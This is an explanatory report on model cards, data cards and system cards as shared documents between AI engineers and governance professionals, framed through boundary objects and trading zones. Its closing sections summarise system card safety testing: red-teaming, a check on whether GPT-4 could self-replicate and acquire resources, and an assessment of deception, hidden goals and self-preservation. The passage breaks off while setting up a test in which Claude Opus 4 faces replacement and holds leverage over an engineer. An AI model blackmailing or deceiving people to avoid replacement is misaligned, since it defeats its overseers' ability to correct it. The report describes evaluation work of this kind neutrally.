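# How model cards, incident databases and other shared documents connect AI engineers and governance professionals

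## How groups can cooperate without agreeing: boundary objects and trading zones

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish documents about their systems, and outside organisations keep lists and databases about the same systems. Two broad groups use this material. "AI engineers" here means the people who build, train and test AI models, including safety researchers inside companies. "Governance professionals" means the people who set or check the rules for AI: regulators, legislators' staff, lawyers, compliance teams, auditors and analysts in civil society organisations.

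A typical document that both groups use is the model card, a structured description of a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. Each reader can use it without knowing what the other is looking for. An engineer choosing a model for a translation product may go straight to the test results to see which languages the developer tried. A hospital's lawyer may open the same card to find out whether the developer advises against medical use, since the answer could matter if a patient is harmed.

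Some people value this looseness because it lets groups with different aims work together. Others want strict templates so that readers can compare systems. Still others see the documents as a substitute for oversight. Oversight here means that someone outside the development team can check a claim about an AI system and ensure that the result has consequences. The underlying problem is older than AI, and two ideas from the study of science, the boundary object and the trading zone, help describe it.

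### The museum at Berkeley

A boundary object is something that several groups use, loose enough to fit each group's work and stable enough that they all recognise it as the same thing. Star and Griesemer (1989) developed the idea in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, using the early records of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director.

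Grinnell wanted to extend Darwin's theory. Darwin had said little about the environmental forces that drive species to adapt, and Grinnell hoped to show how environments change and cause species to change with them. For that he needed decades of detailed records of which animals lived where, far more than he could gather alone. He also wanted, as he wrote to Alexander, "a center of authority on this coast".

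Alexander had little interest in the theory. She saw the animals of California disappearing as farms and towns spread, and wanted a careful record of them. She paid for the building, the salaries and the expeditions, approved spending in minute detail, and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. The amateur collectors enjoyed the outdoor life, hoped to play a part in real science, and wanted their conservation work to be taken seriously. University administrators were trying to catch up with the eastern universities, and valued the museum for the money and prestige it brought in, which annoyed Alexander. Backwoods trappers mostly wanted cash. Alexander complained in 1911 that it was next to impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which could break the skull and make it a poor specimen.

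Grinnell gave these people instructions rather than trying to convert them to his theory. In one of his course handouts, he told collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single running series, whether it was a skin, nest, egg or road-kill. They were to record the exact place of capture, with altitude and county, and to enter the data in the same fixed order on the tag and in the notebook. He also told them to "attend minutely to proper punctuation" and to write full notes even when the information looked trivial, because nobody could anticipate what later researchers would need.

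The records had to be this exact because of how the museum's zoologists used them. The zoologists compiled checklists of the species and subspecies present at each place from the labels and field notes. They plotted the ranges on a map and looked for groups of species whose ranges ended in the same places. They then drew separate maps of environmental factors, laid these over the animal maps, and ranked the factors by how closely their boundaries matched those of the species. A collector who wrote down the wrong county could therefore spoil a result several steps later.

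Star and Griesemer credit much of the museum's success to this focus on method. The instructions specified how to collect but not why, and although they were strict, a person with no training in biology could follow them. A collector who saw the work as saving California's wildlife and a zoologist who saw it as testing a theory of evolution could agree that a label needed an altitude, and they seldom had to discuss their other differences. The collectors went on camping trips and kept hobby collections much as before.

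Grinnell also had leverage, because collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to meet his standards. He preferred to buy material that had already been collected and could be inspected. Whoever received a specimen could compare it with its label and reject it. But he could not demand too much, since amateurs who were already struggling to camp in the wilderness and catch wary animals would not put up with endless paperwork. Star and Griesemer even say that protocols that simply impose one group's view on the others are sure to fail. One museum is limited evidence for such a general claim, and they describe their own discussion as "suggestive rather than conclusive".

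### Four kinds of boundary object

Star and Griesemer describe boundary objects as loosely structured when several groups share them and much more structured when one group uses them for its own purposes. They found four kinds at the museum.

A repository is an ordered set of items with a standard index, such as a library or the museum's collection of specimens. People can take what they need without negotiating their purposes with anyone else. This helps when groups work in different units, such as when one person wants a single bird and another wants every record from a valley.

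An ideal type is a diagram, atlas or other description that fits no particular case exactly. In the museum, the example is the species. No individual animal matches the description exactly, but it is vague enough for a trapper, a collector and a theorist all to apply it to the cases they encounter.

Coincident boundaries are objects with the same outline but different contents, such as the state of California. Collectors and conservationists drew maps of the state that looked like ordinary road maps, with campsites, trails and good places to collect. Professional biologists filled the same state borders with shaded ecological "life zones". The groups could work separately and still refer to the same place.

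Standardized forms help people who work far apart communicate. Collectors filled one in when they obtained an animal, so Berkeley received the same kinds of information in the same format, regardless of who had caught the animal or where. The forms left out the uncertainties of the particular day in the field.

Star and Griesemer were writing about zoology, and they warned that their list was not exhaustive. The following table pairs each kind with an AI document or category, and those pairings are this report's own.

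| Kind | In the museum | In AI | What the users have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized form | Collecting form | Model card | A set of headings to fill in |
| Repository | Collection of specimens | Incident database, an indexed collection of reports of harms or near-harms involving AI | An index, from which each user takes different items |
| Ideal type | The species | Risk taxonomy, a classification of the harms AI may cause | General descriptions that each user fits to particular cases |
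| Coincident boundary | The outline of California | The legal category "frontier model", roughly the most capable general-purpose models | An outline, which engineers fill with technical properties and lawyers with duties |

These documents fit Star and Griesemer's categories only approximately. An incident database may have a form for submitting reports, which makes it both a repository and a standardized form, but Star and Griesemer expected such mixtures. A more serious difference is who fills in the form. Grinnell designed his forms for other people to complete, and he could inspect the specimens they sent him. A company that builds a model normally writes the model card itself, and readers often can't examine the model to check what the card says.

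### Star's correction

The 1989 article became one of the most cited in its field, with more than 6,300 citations on Google Scholar by April 2016 (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016, *Boundary Objects in Information Science*). In a 2010 essay, available in German translation in *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (Star, 2017), Star complained that many people who took up the idea had kept only part of it. She wrote that "boundary object" had become almost a synonym for interpretive flexibility, the capacity of one object to mean different things to different groups.

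Star considered that flexibility one of three components of a boundary object. The second is a working arrangement between particular groups, in which the object takes its structure from the information they need to get something done together. The third is that the groups have to move back and forth between the loose version they share and the tighter version each adapts for itself.

She used the American flag to show what goes missing when people forget the other two components. The flag obviously means different things to different Americans, but that observation explains little. She thought it would be more interesting to study how the people who make, advertise and distribute flags work together. Almost anything is open to several interpretations, so the concept is useful only at certain scales, and she considered it most useful at the scale of organisations. Huvila and colleagues summarise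 her point by saying that objects stop working as boundary objects when the groups are too large and varied, or too small and alike. Noticing that engineers and lawyers read a model card differently therefore teaches us little about it. We need to know what each group does with the card in its work, and whether anything comes back to the people who wrote it.

A case in Star's essay shows that smooth cooperation is not a reliable sign of accuracy. In the nineteenth century the British physician David Ferrier mapped the functions of a monkey's brain by applying electric current to its surface. He had no human subjects, so he copied the circles from the monkey map onto a drawing of a human brain. The result was inaccurate, and Star compares it to explaining the traffic of Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. Ferrier's paper was still an enormous success. Clinicians and laboratory researchers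 could point to the same places on the drawing and exchange data about them, and when one group needed a proper map for surgery or for studying injuries, it adapted the drawing.

She also wrote that, over time, administrators and regulators tend to try to control the movement between the shared version of a boundary object and the local ones, and to make the versions equivalent. In her example, digital mapping, geographic information systems put coordinates and databases underneath older maps and descriptions, which reduces the difference between the common map and each group's own version.

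Every standard of this sort has cases that don't fit, and these go into residual categories. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, gives familiar examples from opinion surveys: "none of the above", "not applicable", "etc." She had found another example in her work on Victorian medicine. Doctors gave the families of epileptic patients printed checklists for symptoms and times of seizures. In the margins, the families wrote down things the sheet had no space for, such as too much hot soup the day before, exposure to the night air, or a carriage ride alone. The doctors set aside these notes, which were then lost in the files.

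Grinnell's museum also had leftovers that fit none of its categories. While reading through a box of receipts from an expedition to the Mojave Desert, Star found a dried-out bluebird. A man had found it in his front yard and sent it to Grinnell with a letter asking what it was. The bird had no scientific use without a proper label or a note of its habitat, but Grinnell had kept it. Star thought that people whose concerns are left over in this way may in time build new shared objects around them, and the cycle then starts again. For anyone designing a template for AI documents, this means that stricter headings make documents easier to compare but also leave out concerns that don't fit, and these omissions are hard to see from inside the template.

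### The objection from power

Huvila argues in *The politics of boundary objects* (2011) that bridging the differences between groups need not be neutral or consensual. He studies archaeological reports, which pass between communities with conflicting interests, including field archaeologists, heritage managers and land developers. He treats these reports as a way for people to maintain dominance within their own community and gain authority over other communities. The people who decide what goes into a report partly determine what everyone else can argue about.

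The Berkeley study offers some support for this objection. Star and Griesemer admit to a managerial bias, since they describe the museum's director and sponsor much more fully than its amateur collectors. This is partly because the university kept the papers of the people who ran the museum in one place, while the traces of the collectors were scattered. The museum may look harmonious partly because of whose letters survived. Star and Griesemer also thank a referee for pointing out the limits of a model built on cooperation and the importance of conflict and authority.

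The review by Huvila and colleagues also distinguishes between objects that are bridges because people in different communities find them useful and objects that are called bridges because a manager has promoted them that way. This distinction is especially relevant to official documents, because a company or a legislature can produce a document and promote it as a bridge whenever it chooses, but whether the document is useful depends on its readers.

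Still, a form can strengthen its designer's position while giving other people usable information. Grinnell's rules made him an authority, and they also let amateurs who could not have published theory make a lasting contribution to zoology. The objection is a reason to ask who chose the headings, and what that person or company would have preferred to leave out, but it does not show that shared documents fail.

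### Trading zones

*Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) describes a similar problem in the history of physics. Galison had found that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers formed separate subcultures. Experimenters had their own conferences, journals and ways of circulating drafts, and they used different grounds from theorists for accepting that an effect was real. The more thoroughly he documented this separation, the harder it became to explain how the groups worked together.

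Galison's answer was the trading zone, a place where groups with different beliefs coordinate locally without agreeing on the meaning of what they exchange. Suppose one person trades a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to one of them and a decoration to the other, but they only have to agree on the swap. Galison calls this limited shared meaning a thin description, in contrast to the thick description each person could give of what the same object means in their own life.

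Groups that trade for long enough can develop a shared language. Galison borrowed this idea from linguists who study pidgins and creoles. Pidgins are reduced languages that people build when they have to deal with each other but share no mother tongue, while creoles are complete enough for children to learn as a first language. Scientific fields can develop in the same way. Biochemistry began as a meeting of two disciplines and is now a field in which students train from the start. Not every exchange gets this far. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to establish a field called "neutronics", but it barely developed.

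A simplified language of this kind can still be difficult. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. The first volume, for experimenters, gave rules for drawing diagrams, turning them into a mathematical expression and solving it. The second, for theorists, contained the proofs and the difficulties. Some of the calculations for experimenters were more elaborate than the proofs. The experimenters could do without the surrounding theory, much as Grinnell's collectors could do without his views on evolution.

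Galison's main example is radar in the Second World War, when American physicists and radio engineers had to build working sets together. The engineers needed the physicists' help to design effective microwave circuits, and the physicists needed the engineers' experience to design the apparatus. Radio engineers habitually replaced each complicated component with an "equivalent circuit", a much simpler one that gave the same output for the same input, and ignored everything else about the component. The theorist Julian Schwinger learned to calculate this way for the radar programme. After the war he used the same approach in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and matter, where it helped him get finite, precise predictions from equations that had not yielded them before.

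Galison also uses the radar case to answer the criticism that the idea of trade assumes the two sides are equal. The physicists had far more prestige than the engineers and controlled the programme, yet the engineers' way of calculating became part of the physicists' most abstract theory. Some linguists have argued that when unequal groups build a common language, the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger group the vocabulary, and Galison suspects that something similar happened here. He accepts that a difference in power could be so great that the stronger group would take nothing from the weaker one, but he doubts that such a difference has ever existed.

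This answers only part of the objection. It shows that weaker parties can influence stronger ones, but the radio engineers had something the physicists needed, and the war pressed both sides to produce a working set. A regulator or civil society analyst reading a company's document may have neither advantage. Galison treats boundary objects as a limiting case of his theory, in which an object stands alone, with no rules for combining it with others. By that distinction, a published model card is at most a boundary object. A trading zone would require engineers and governance professionals to deal with each other often enough to develop common terms and ways of using them.

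### A number that two groups could not both have right

Galison's smallest trading zone was a single number. Since the late nineteenth century, mathematicians had tried to count the curves of a given type that fit on certain geometric surfaces. For one of these surfaces they had found 2,875 curves of the simplest type and, by 1986, 609,250 of the next. The third number, n3, looked hard to calculate, and two Norwegian mathematicians wrote a computer program to find it. Meanwhile, a group of string theorists, who treat particles as tiny vibrating strings, said they could produce the same numbers from the way strings scatter off one another. They offered n3 through n10 within hours.

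The physicists and mathematicians found almost everything about each other's approach incomprehensible, but they could compare their answers. The physicists had n3 = 317,206,375, and the mathematicians had n3 = 2,682,549,425, more than eight times as many. The Norwegian mathematicians soon found an error in their program, and correcting it gave them the physicists' figure. The two groups then had good reason to find out what the other was doing, and joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

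Ferrier's brain map and n3 both let groups work together without a common theory, but the map made errors harder to notice and n3 made them easier. The map was vague enough for each group to adjust it privately, so it could circulate widely even though it was wrong. n3 was a number, which left no room for adjustment. Two groups had arrived at it independently, and both could see that their values were incompatible, so somebody could go back to the program and look for the mistake. Groups that agree on little can therefore still learn something unwelcome, provided that what they share is specific enough to be wrong.

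These cases suggest three questions to ask about any document that AI engineers and governance professionals share. The first is whether an outsider can check its statements. The physicists had their own way of reaching n3, and Grinnell could examine the animal in the drawer. A reader who has only the developer's word has no comparable way to check it.

Readers can compare statements from different developers only if the developers report the same kind of information. Grinnell's collectors recorded the same facts in the same order, so their records could be combined on one map. If two companies report results from different tests, their figures can't be compared or even contradict each other.

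It also matters whether a shared document leads to any action. The Norwegian mathematicians corrected their program, and Grinnell could decline to buy a badly labelled skin. When nobody has to act on what a document contains, publishing it may amount to symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible form of a rule without changing what it does.

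## Model cards: the template, how it is filled in and who can use it

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained AI model should publish a record of one or two pages with it. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. They were responding to cases in which people discovered a model's systematic errors only after companies had put it to use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Customers had little chance of learning this in advance, because the documentation, where any existed, contained very little about performance, intended uses or likely failures.

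The main remedy Mitchell and colleagues proposed was disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for different groups. An average can hide a serious failure. If a face detector is tested on 900 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, and finds 98% of the lighter-skinned faces but only 68% of the darker-skinned ones, its overall score is still 95%.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends reporting results for combinations of characteristics, and cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to show why. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women, because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so Black women had no chance of getting either job.

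The template has nine sections. The table shows them alongside one of the proposal's two example cards, which covers a real product, Perspective API. This online service scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive them out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed the classifier that produces the scores.

| Section | What the developer should give | Entry in the toxicity card |
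|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | A convolutional neural network that Jigsaw developed in 2017 |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Supporting human moderators and giving feedback to comment writers; not for fully automated moderation or judgments about specific individuals |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Terms for sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
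| Metrics | Performance measures and the reasons for choosing them | Pinned AUC, which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments about each group |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Artificial sentences, made by swapping identity terms into templates |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise a minimum | Proprietary; includes comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times, with crowdsourced labels |
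| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Results by identity term for versions 1 and 5 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and steps to reduce them | Five values that guide the team; no use of a commenter's history, for privacy reasons |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | The test sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments |

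Developers can adapt these sections to the model and don't have to reveal proprietary training techniques. If developers can't share the training data, Mitchell and colleagues ask only for basic details, such as a breakdown of the data by group. The toxicity card names some of the data sources but gives no such breakdown.

### Two readers of the same card

Mitchell and colleagues expected model reporting to "hold different meaning" for different people. They listed AI practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, people who know enough about machine learning to adapt one, and people affected by a model. They hoped affected people might use a card to pursue remedies.

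A newspaper might want to use the toxicity classifier on its comment pages. Version 1 separated toxic from harmless comments poorly when they contained the words "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and version 5 did much better. An engineer at the newspaper would therefore choose version 5. Because the test sentences are so narrow, she might also try the classifier on real comments about gay people before deciding what score should send a comment for review. The newspaper's compliance lawyer could read the same results as evidence for a possible discrimination complaint. He would want to know which version the newspaper had used, on what dates, and whether anyone there had seen the card.

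The engineer and the lawyer also read the entry on intended use differently. For the engineer, the advice against fully automated moderation is a design requirement, since she has to build a queue and somebody has to staff it. For the lawyer, it is a question of responsibility, because if the newspaper lets the software delete comments by itself and a reader sues, Jigsaw can point out that it advised against this. A thin description, in Galison's sense, is enough for the two colleagues to work together, because they only have to agree on the version number and the advice.

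Readers may look for different error rates in the same field of a model card. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about false negatives, when the system misses someone it should have found, while the people under surveillance may care more about false positives, when it picks out someone it should have ignored. Mitchell and colleagues recommend publishing all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.

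Outsiders could check part of the toxicity card. The test sentences were open source, so anyone with access to the classifier could rerun them and compare the scores. They could not check the training data, which was proprietary. Some users had noticed the problem with version 1 for themselves, and the Perspective team had changed the model before this card appeared. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have helped the team find the bias earlier. That is plausible, but the example can't confirm it.

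The larger weakness is that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges this and considers it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. It therefore recommends using cards alongside other methods, such as third-party audits.

### Data Cards as boundary objects

In *Data Cards*, a later paper from Google, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a similar document for datasets. They write that Data Cards are "designed as boundary objects", citing Star and Griesemer. In their account, engineers, product managers and policy specialists can each use a card to make decisions in the vocabulary of their own field and "without consensus". They also claim "a high degree of interpretive flexibility" for the cards, citing the 2010 essay in which Star complained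 that people had reduced her concept to interpretive flexibility.

One of their case studies comes closer to Star's full definition. A research team had made a dataset of 30,000 images, with 100,000 boxes drawn around people and labels for each person's apparent gender and age. The Data Card recorded that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The company's internal reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable, so they asked the team. Such a share was fairly typical for this kind of data, and the team attributed it to the 30% of boxes that each covered less than 1% of the image. The team then added a section on the boxes to the card, with new charts. This revision in response to the reviewers' question is the movement between shared and local versions that Star considered essential.

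These reviewers worked for the same company as the dataset's creators and could talk to them, which a lawyer who downloads a published card usually can't do. Pushkarna and colleagues were also assessing their own invention, and they describe their evidence as qualitative and anecdotal.

They also report several failures. Over 24 months they worked with 12 teams to produce 22 cards, and found that people tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template. This saved time but carried errors from one card to the next. People who were unsure of an answer wrote "N/A". When teams deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, nobody could recover the ones that later turned out to matter.

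### What developers fill in

Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. About 43% (32,111) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers identified each card's sections by keyword, so their figures show which sections were present but not whether the contents were true.

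| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly filled in what another developer would need to reproduce or adapt the model, such as its settings and training data. They left out much of what a governance professional would look for. Even the cards with an evaluation section tended to give one overall score for a test set, although the main purpose of the original proposal was to report results separately for different groups. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares for most other sections were falling.

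This is partly because some sections take more effort to write than others. Hugging Face's own research with users had found that limitations and intended uses were the hardest sections to write. About 85% of the environmental sections matched the standard text of two automated tools, which build a model and write part of its card at the same time. A section that takes no effort is more likely to appear, but software can't easily supply a developer's reasons for advising against medical use.

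Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect downloads. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each, taking about 40 minutes per card. They uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. A control group of 92 similar models received no new cards. They estimated the effect as the change in downloads for the models with new cards minus the change for the control group over the same weeks, which is meant to remove the influence of anything that affected all the models at once.

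Downloads rose by 29.0% in the later batch (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the earlier batch they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but this explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. In any case, more downloads would show only that cards bring users to a model, not that those users chose more suitable models or avoided harm.

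Those figures describe 2022, and cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had one, but that the cards' quality and structure were highly uneven.

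Newer studies of model card contents are harder to compare because each uses its own sample and definitions. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs, while several categories that matter for transparency appeared in fewer than half. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 automatically generated inventories of what Hugging Face models contain. Model-card documentation was the least complete of five categories, with an average coverage of 19.5%. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. A governance professional can now expect almost any widely used model on Hugging Face to have a card, but the information still varies from card to card.

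### What lawyers and civil society analysts make of the cards

Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, put documents of this kind in front of governance professionals. Between July and October 2023 they interviewed 19 people with experience of informing AI policy, 13 from civil society organisations and six from law and regulation. Sixteen were in the United States. Each online session lasted an hour and had three activities:

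- Participants imagined an ideal document and suggested questions that it should answer.
- They picked one of five real types of document from Google, Microsoft and Meta, opened a completed example and thought aloud as they read it. Model cards and Data Cards were among the choices.
- They discussed hypothetical scenarios and proposed other designs or processes that might hold companies to account.

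The participants considered such documents valuable but also had concerns, which Kawakami and colleagues sorted into four barriers. One was that the needs of companies came before people affected by AI. A civil society researcher was glad that Google's card for a face detection model dealt with unequal accuracy, the problem Buolamwini had exposed. But the community groups she had talked to feared more than inaccuracy, and she said that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". An attorney who read a face recognition card objected that it separated the model from its uses, where the harm occurs.

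Participants also suspected companies of publishing documents mainly for models that made them look good. Outside criticism would be most useful for unfinished or controversial models, but company lawyers have reason to oppose publication, because a written admission of a risk can be used as evidence that the company knew about it.

Another barrier was too much faith in transparency. One researcher said that policymakers and campaigners ask for transparency because it offends the fewest people, and that "it's not always clear what, then, gets done with that transparency". Another participant read a list of limitations for a product that detects emotion in text, and thought they were too serious for disclosure to justify selling the product.

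Participants thought that some documents shifted responsibility onto users. Microsoft's Transparency Notes open by explaining that system owners' choices affect how a system performs. A civil society researcher took this as a warning that customers would be blamed, and would have preferred Microsoft to begin with its own choices and their effects.

The research took place at Microsoft, and that probably influenced who took part. Some people Kawakami and colleagues approached refused on moral grounds to join a study funded by a technology company, so the researchers suspect that their sample leans towards people who are optimistic about the industry's efforts. If they are right, the study is missing the most critical readers and understates how much distrust there is. The study also recorded what participants believed about companies' motives but did not establish what those motives were.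 Nobody in the study showed, for example, that a company had withheld a particular card because it was embarrassing.

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, are more hopeful. They work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society organisation in the United States, and reviewed 37 proposed types of documentation and 22 publications with evidence about their use. They identify four ways in which documents could improve governance:

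- They could tell later users about a system's risks and proper uses.
- They could help teams with different expertise work together.
- They could prompt developers to think about ethics.
- They could improve development and governance more generally, for instance by giving auditors something to work from.

Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge that direct evidence that documentation improves governance is limited. In one study they cite, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once a researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan. The review also found that practitioners often skim a document and then arrange a meeting. This supports the idea that documents help people cooperate, but mainly when they can also talk to each other. Inside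 companies, the people who write the documents are often not the ones who benefit from them, and managers reward them more for building products than for writing documentation.

The groups disagree largely because they have different readers in mind. The benefits in Winecoff and Bogen's review arise largely inside organisations, where a reader can question the author and perhaps delay a launch. The participants in the Microsoft study were outsiders, and they complained mostly about which models companies document and what happens afterwards. A better template could give them more information about how people use a model, but it could not make a company publish a card for an unfinished product or withdraw a harmful product.

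### Plainer cards for policymakers

Many policymakers can't understand model cards at all. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) design a plain-language version that companies could adopt voluntarily and federal agencies could adapt. It would cover the model's purpose, data, performance, known limitations, foreign competitors and effects on society. Companies that took part would receive public recognition.

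As an example, they rewrite passages from the card for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. Meta calls it an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". In their version, the model uses mathematical functions to predict relationships between pieces of text. A legislator would find this easier to follow, but the rewriting also changes the content, so somebody has to check a card that has been rewritten for policymakers. Their version leaves out Meta's figure of about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, of training data. It also adds that no human monitored the basic training process, a statement that does not appear in the passages they quote from Meta.

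Their other example is about omission. In 2023 researchers found child sexual abuse material in image data from LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes datasets for AI training. In 2024 the card for a popular model trained on LAION data still did not mention the finding, and warned only that the data were uncurated and might include disturbing content. The card also described a filter for unsafe images but did not disclose that, in a check of 3,000 image and caption pairs, the filter had correctly tagged only four of the twelve harmful ones. Plain language would not have fixed this, because a developer can leave facts out of a simple card too. Under this proposal a developer could also decline to write a simple card.

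### A Dutch institute that writes its own cards

Fontys ICT, a Dutch institute of higher education, writes its own cards for the models it uses. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a six-month pilot in which 300 staff and students accessed models from several companies through one system controlled by the institute. The companies' information was scattered across privacy policies, terms of service and technical appendices, so the institute collected it in its own cards.

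These cards have 12 sections. Several address an institution's concerns rather than a developer's, such as where the provider processes data, what the model costs, which alternatives exist and who may use it. One team writes all the cards under the same headings, which makes it easier to compare models from rival companies. The team can also record what a company has not disclosed. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, lists the sources of the model's training data as "undisclosed" and states that the institute has no technical way to confirm that Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days.

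The software uses some of this information to control access. When users first select certain models, they must tick a separate box for each main risk before they can continue. For an earlier Claude model, the boxes covered data processing in the United States, secrecy about training data, the chance of false answers, and cost. Users can't accept everything at once, and those who refuse have to choose another model.

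The full card was much less closely tied to the institute's own decisions. During the pilot, the technical team rather than a separate governance body decided which models to offer, and it had no documented criteria or chain of approval. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 available one day after its release, partly to show how quickly the platform could adapt. The team reviewed requests for direct programming access and refused some, but according to Huijts and Suilen it applied inconsistent standards and kept little record of its reasons. Under their plan for the future, someone will write a card for each proposed model and an authorised body will use it to decide whether to offer the model.

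Huijts and Suilen report that the pilot ran reliably, with strong adoption and no privacy incidents. They built the platform themselves, and they had no comparable group of users without cards, so nobody can tell how much the cards contributed. No provider changed its terms during the six months, so the pilot never tested whether the team would notice a change and correct a card.

Their example card also shows that having the user write the card does not guarantee accuracy. It gives the release date of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as September 2024 and the end of its training data as January 2025, which would mean Anthropic released the model before the training data ended. The model's identifier contains the date 29 September 2025, so the card's author probably typed the wrong year. A reader can catch this mistake because the card gives specific dates that conflict. Huijts and Suilen say they still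 plan to test whether ticking the boxes makes students choose models more carefully, which is harder to check.

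## System cards: one document, several readings

A model card describes one trained model, but many products combine several. The order of posts in an Instagram feed, for example, depends on several models, ranking procedures and product decisions. Meta, which owns Instagram, published a prototype "system card" for this process in 2022 because a model card would have left out too much of it. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) notes that Meta wanted people outside its engineering teams to understand the card. The company warned that simple language could lose technical precision, and that one badly chosen word could spoil an explanation.

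OpenAI used the same name in 2023 for a document with a different purpose. Its GPT-4 system card explained what could go wrong with the model and what the company had done about it before release. More than 50 experts had helped test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found that it probably could not in the setting tested. OpenAI warned that its examples were selective and that many of its evaluations were incomplete.

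Later cards connected the tests more closely to the decision to release a model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the risk in several categories, under a policy of not deploying a model whose risk remained high after safeguards. Companies still arrange this material differently. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents and found that Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro was a short summary, with most of the evidence in a separate safety report. Anthropic puts most of its evidence in the card. Its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 120 pages in May 2025, and the one for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages a year later, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

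Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models shows how many people contribute to such a document:

| Part of the card | Who did the work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Anthropic's Safeguards team | Whether the models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones on sensitive subjects |
| Alignment assessment | Anthropic's researchers, with a separate test by Apollo Research, an outside group | Deception, hidden goals, self-preservation and obedience to harmful instructions |
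| Welfare assessment | Anthropic, with an external evaluation | The model's preferences and possible signs of distress |
| Dangerous capabilities | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside experts; a second Anthropic team criticised the Red Team's report | Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work |
| Safety level | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Which safeguards each model needs |

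The safety level depends on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) because it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed this threshold, and described the stronger safeguards as precautionary and provisional.

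### The blackmail test

The card's most widely reported finding came from the alignment assessment and did not affect that decision. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

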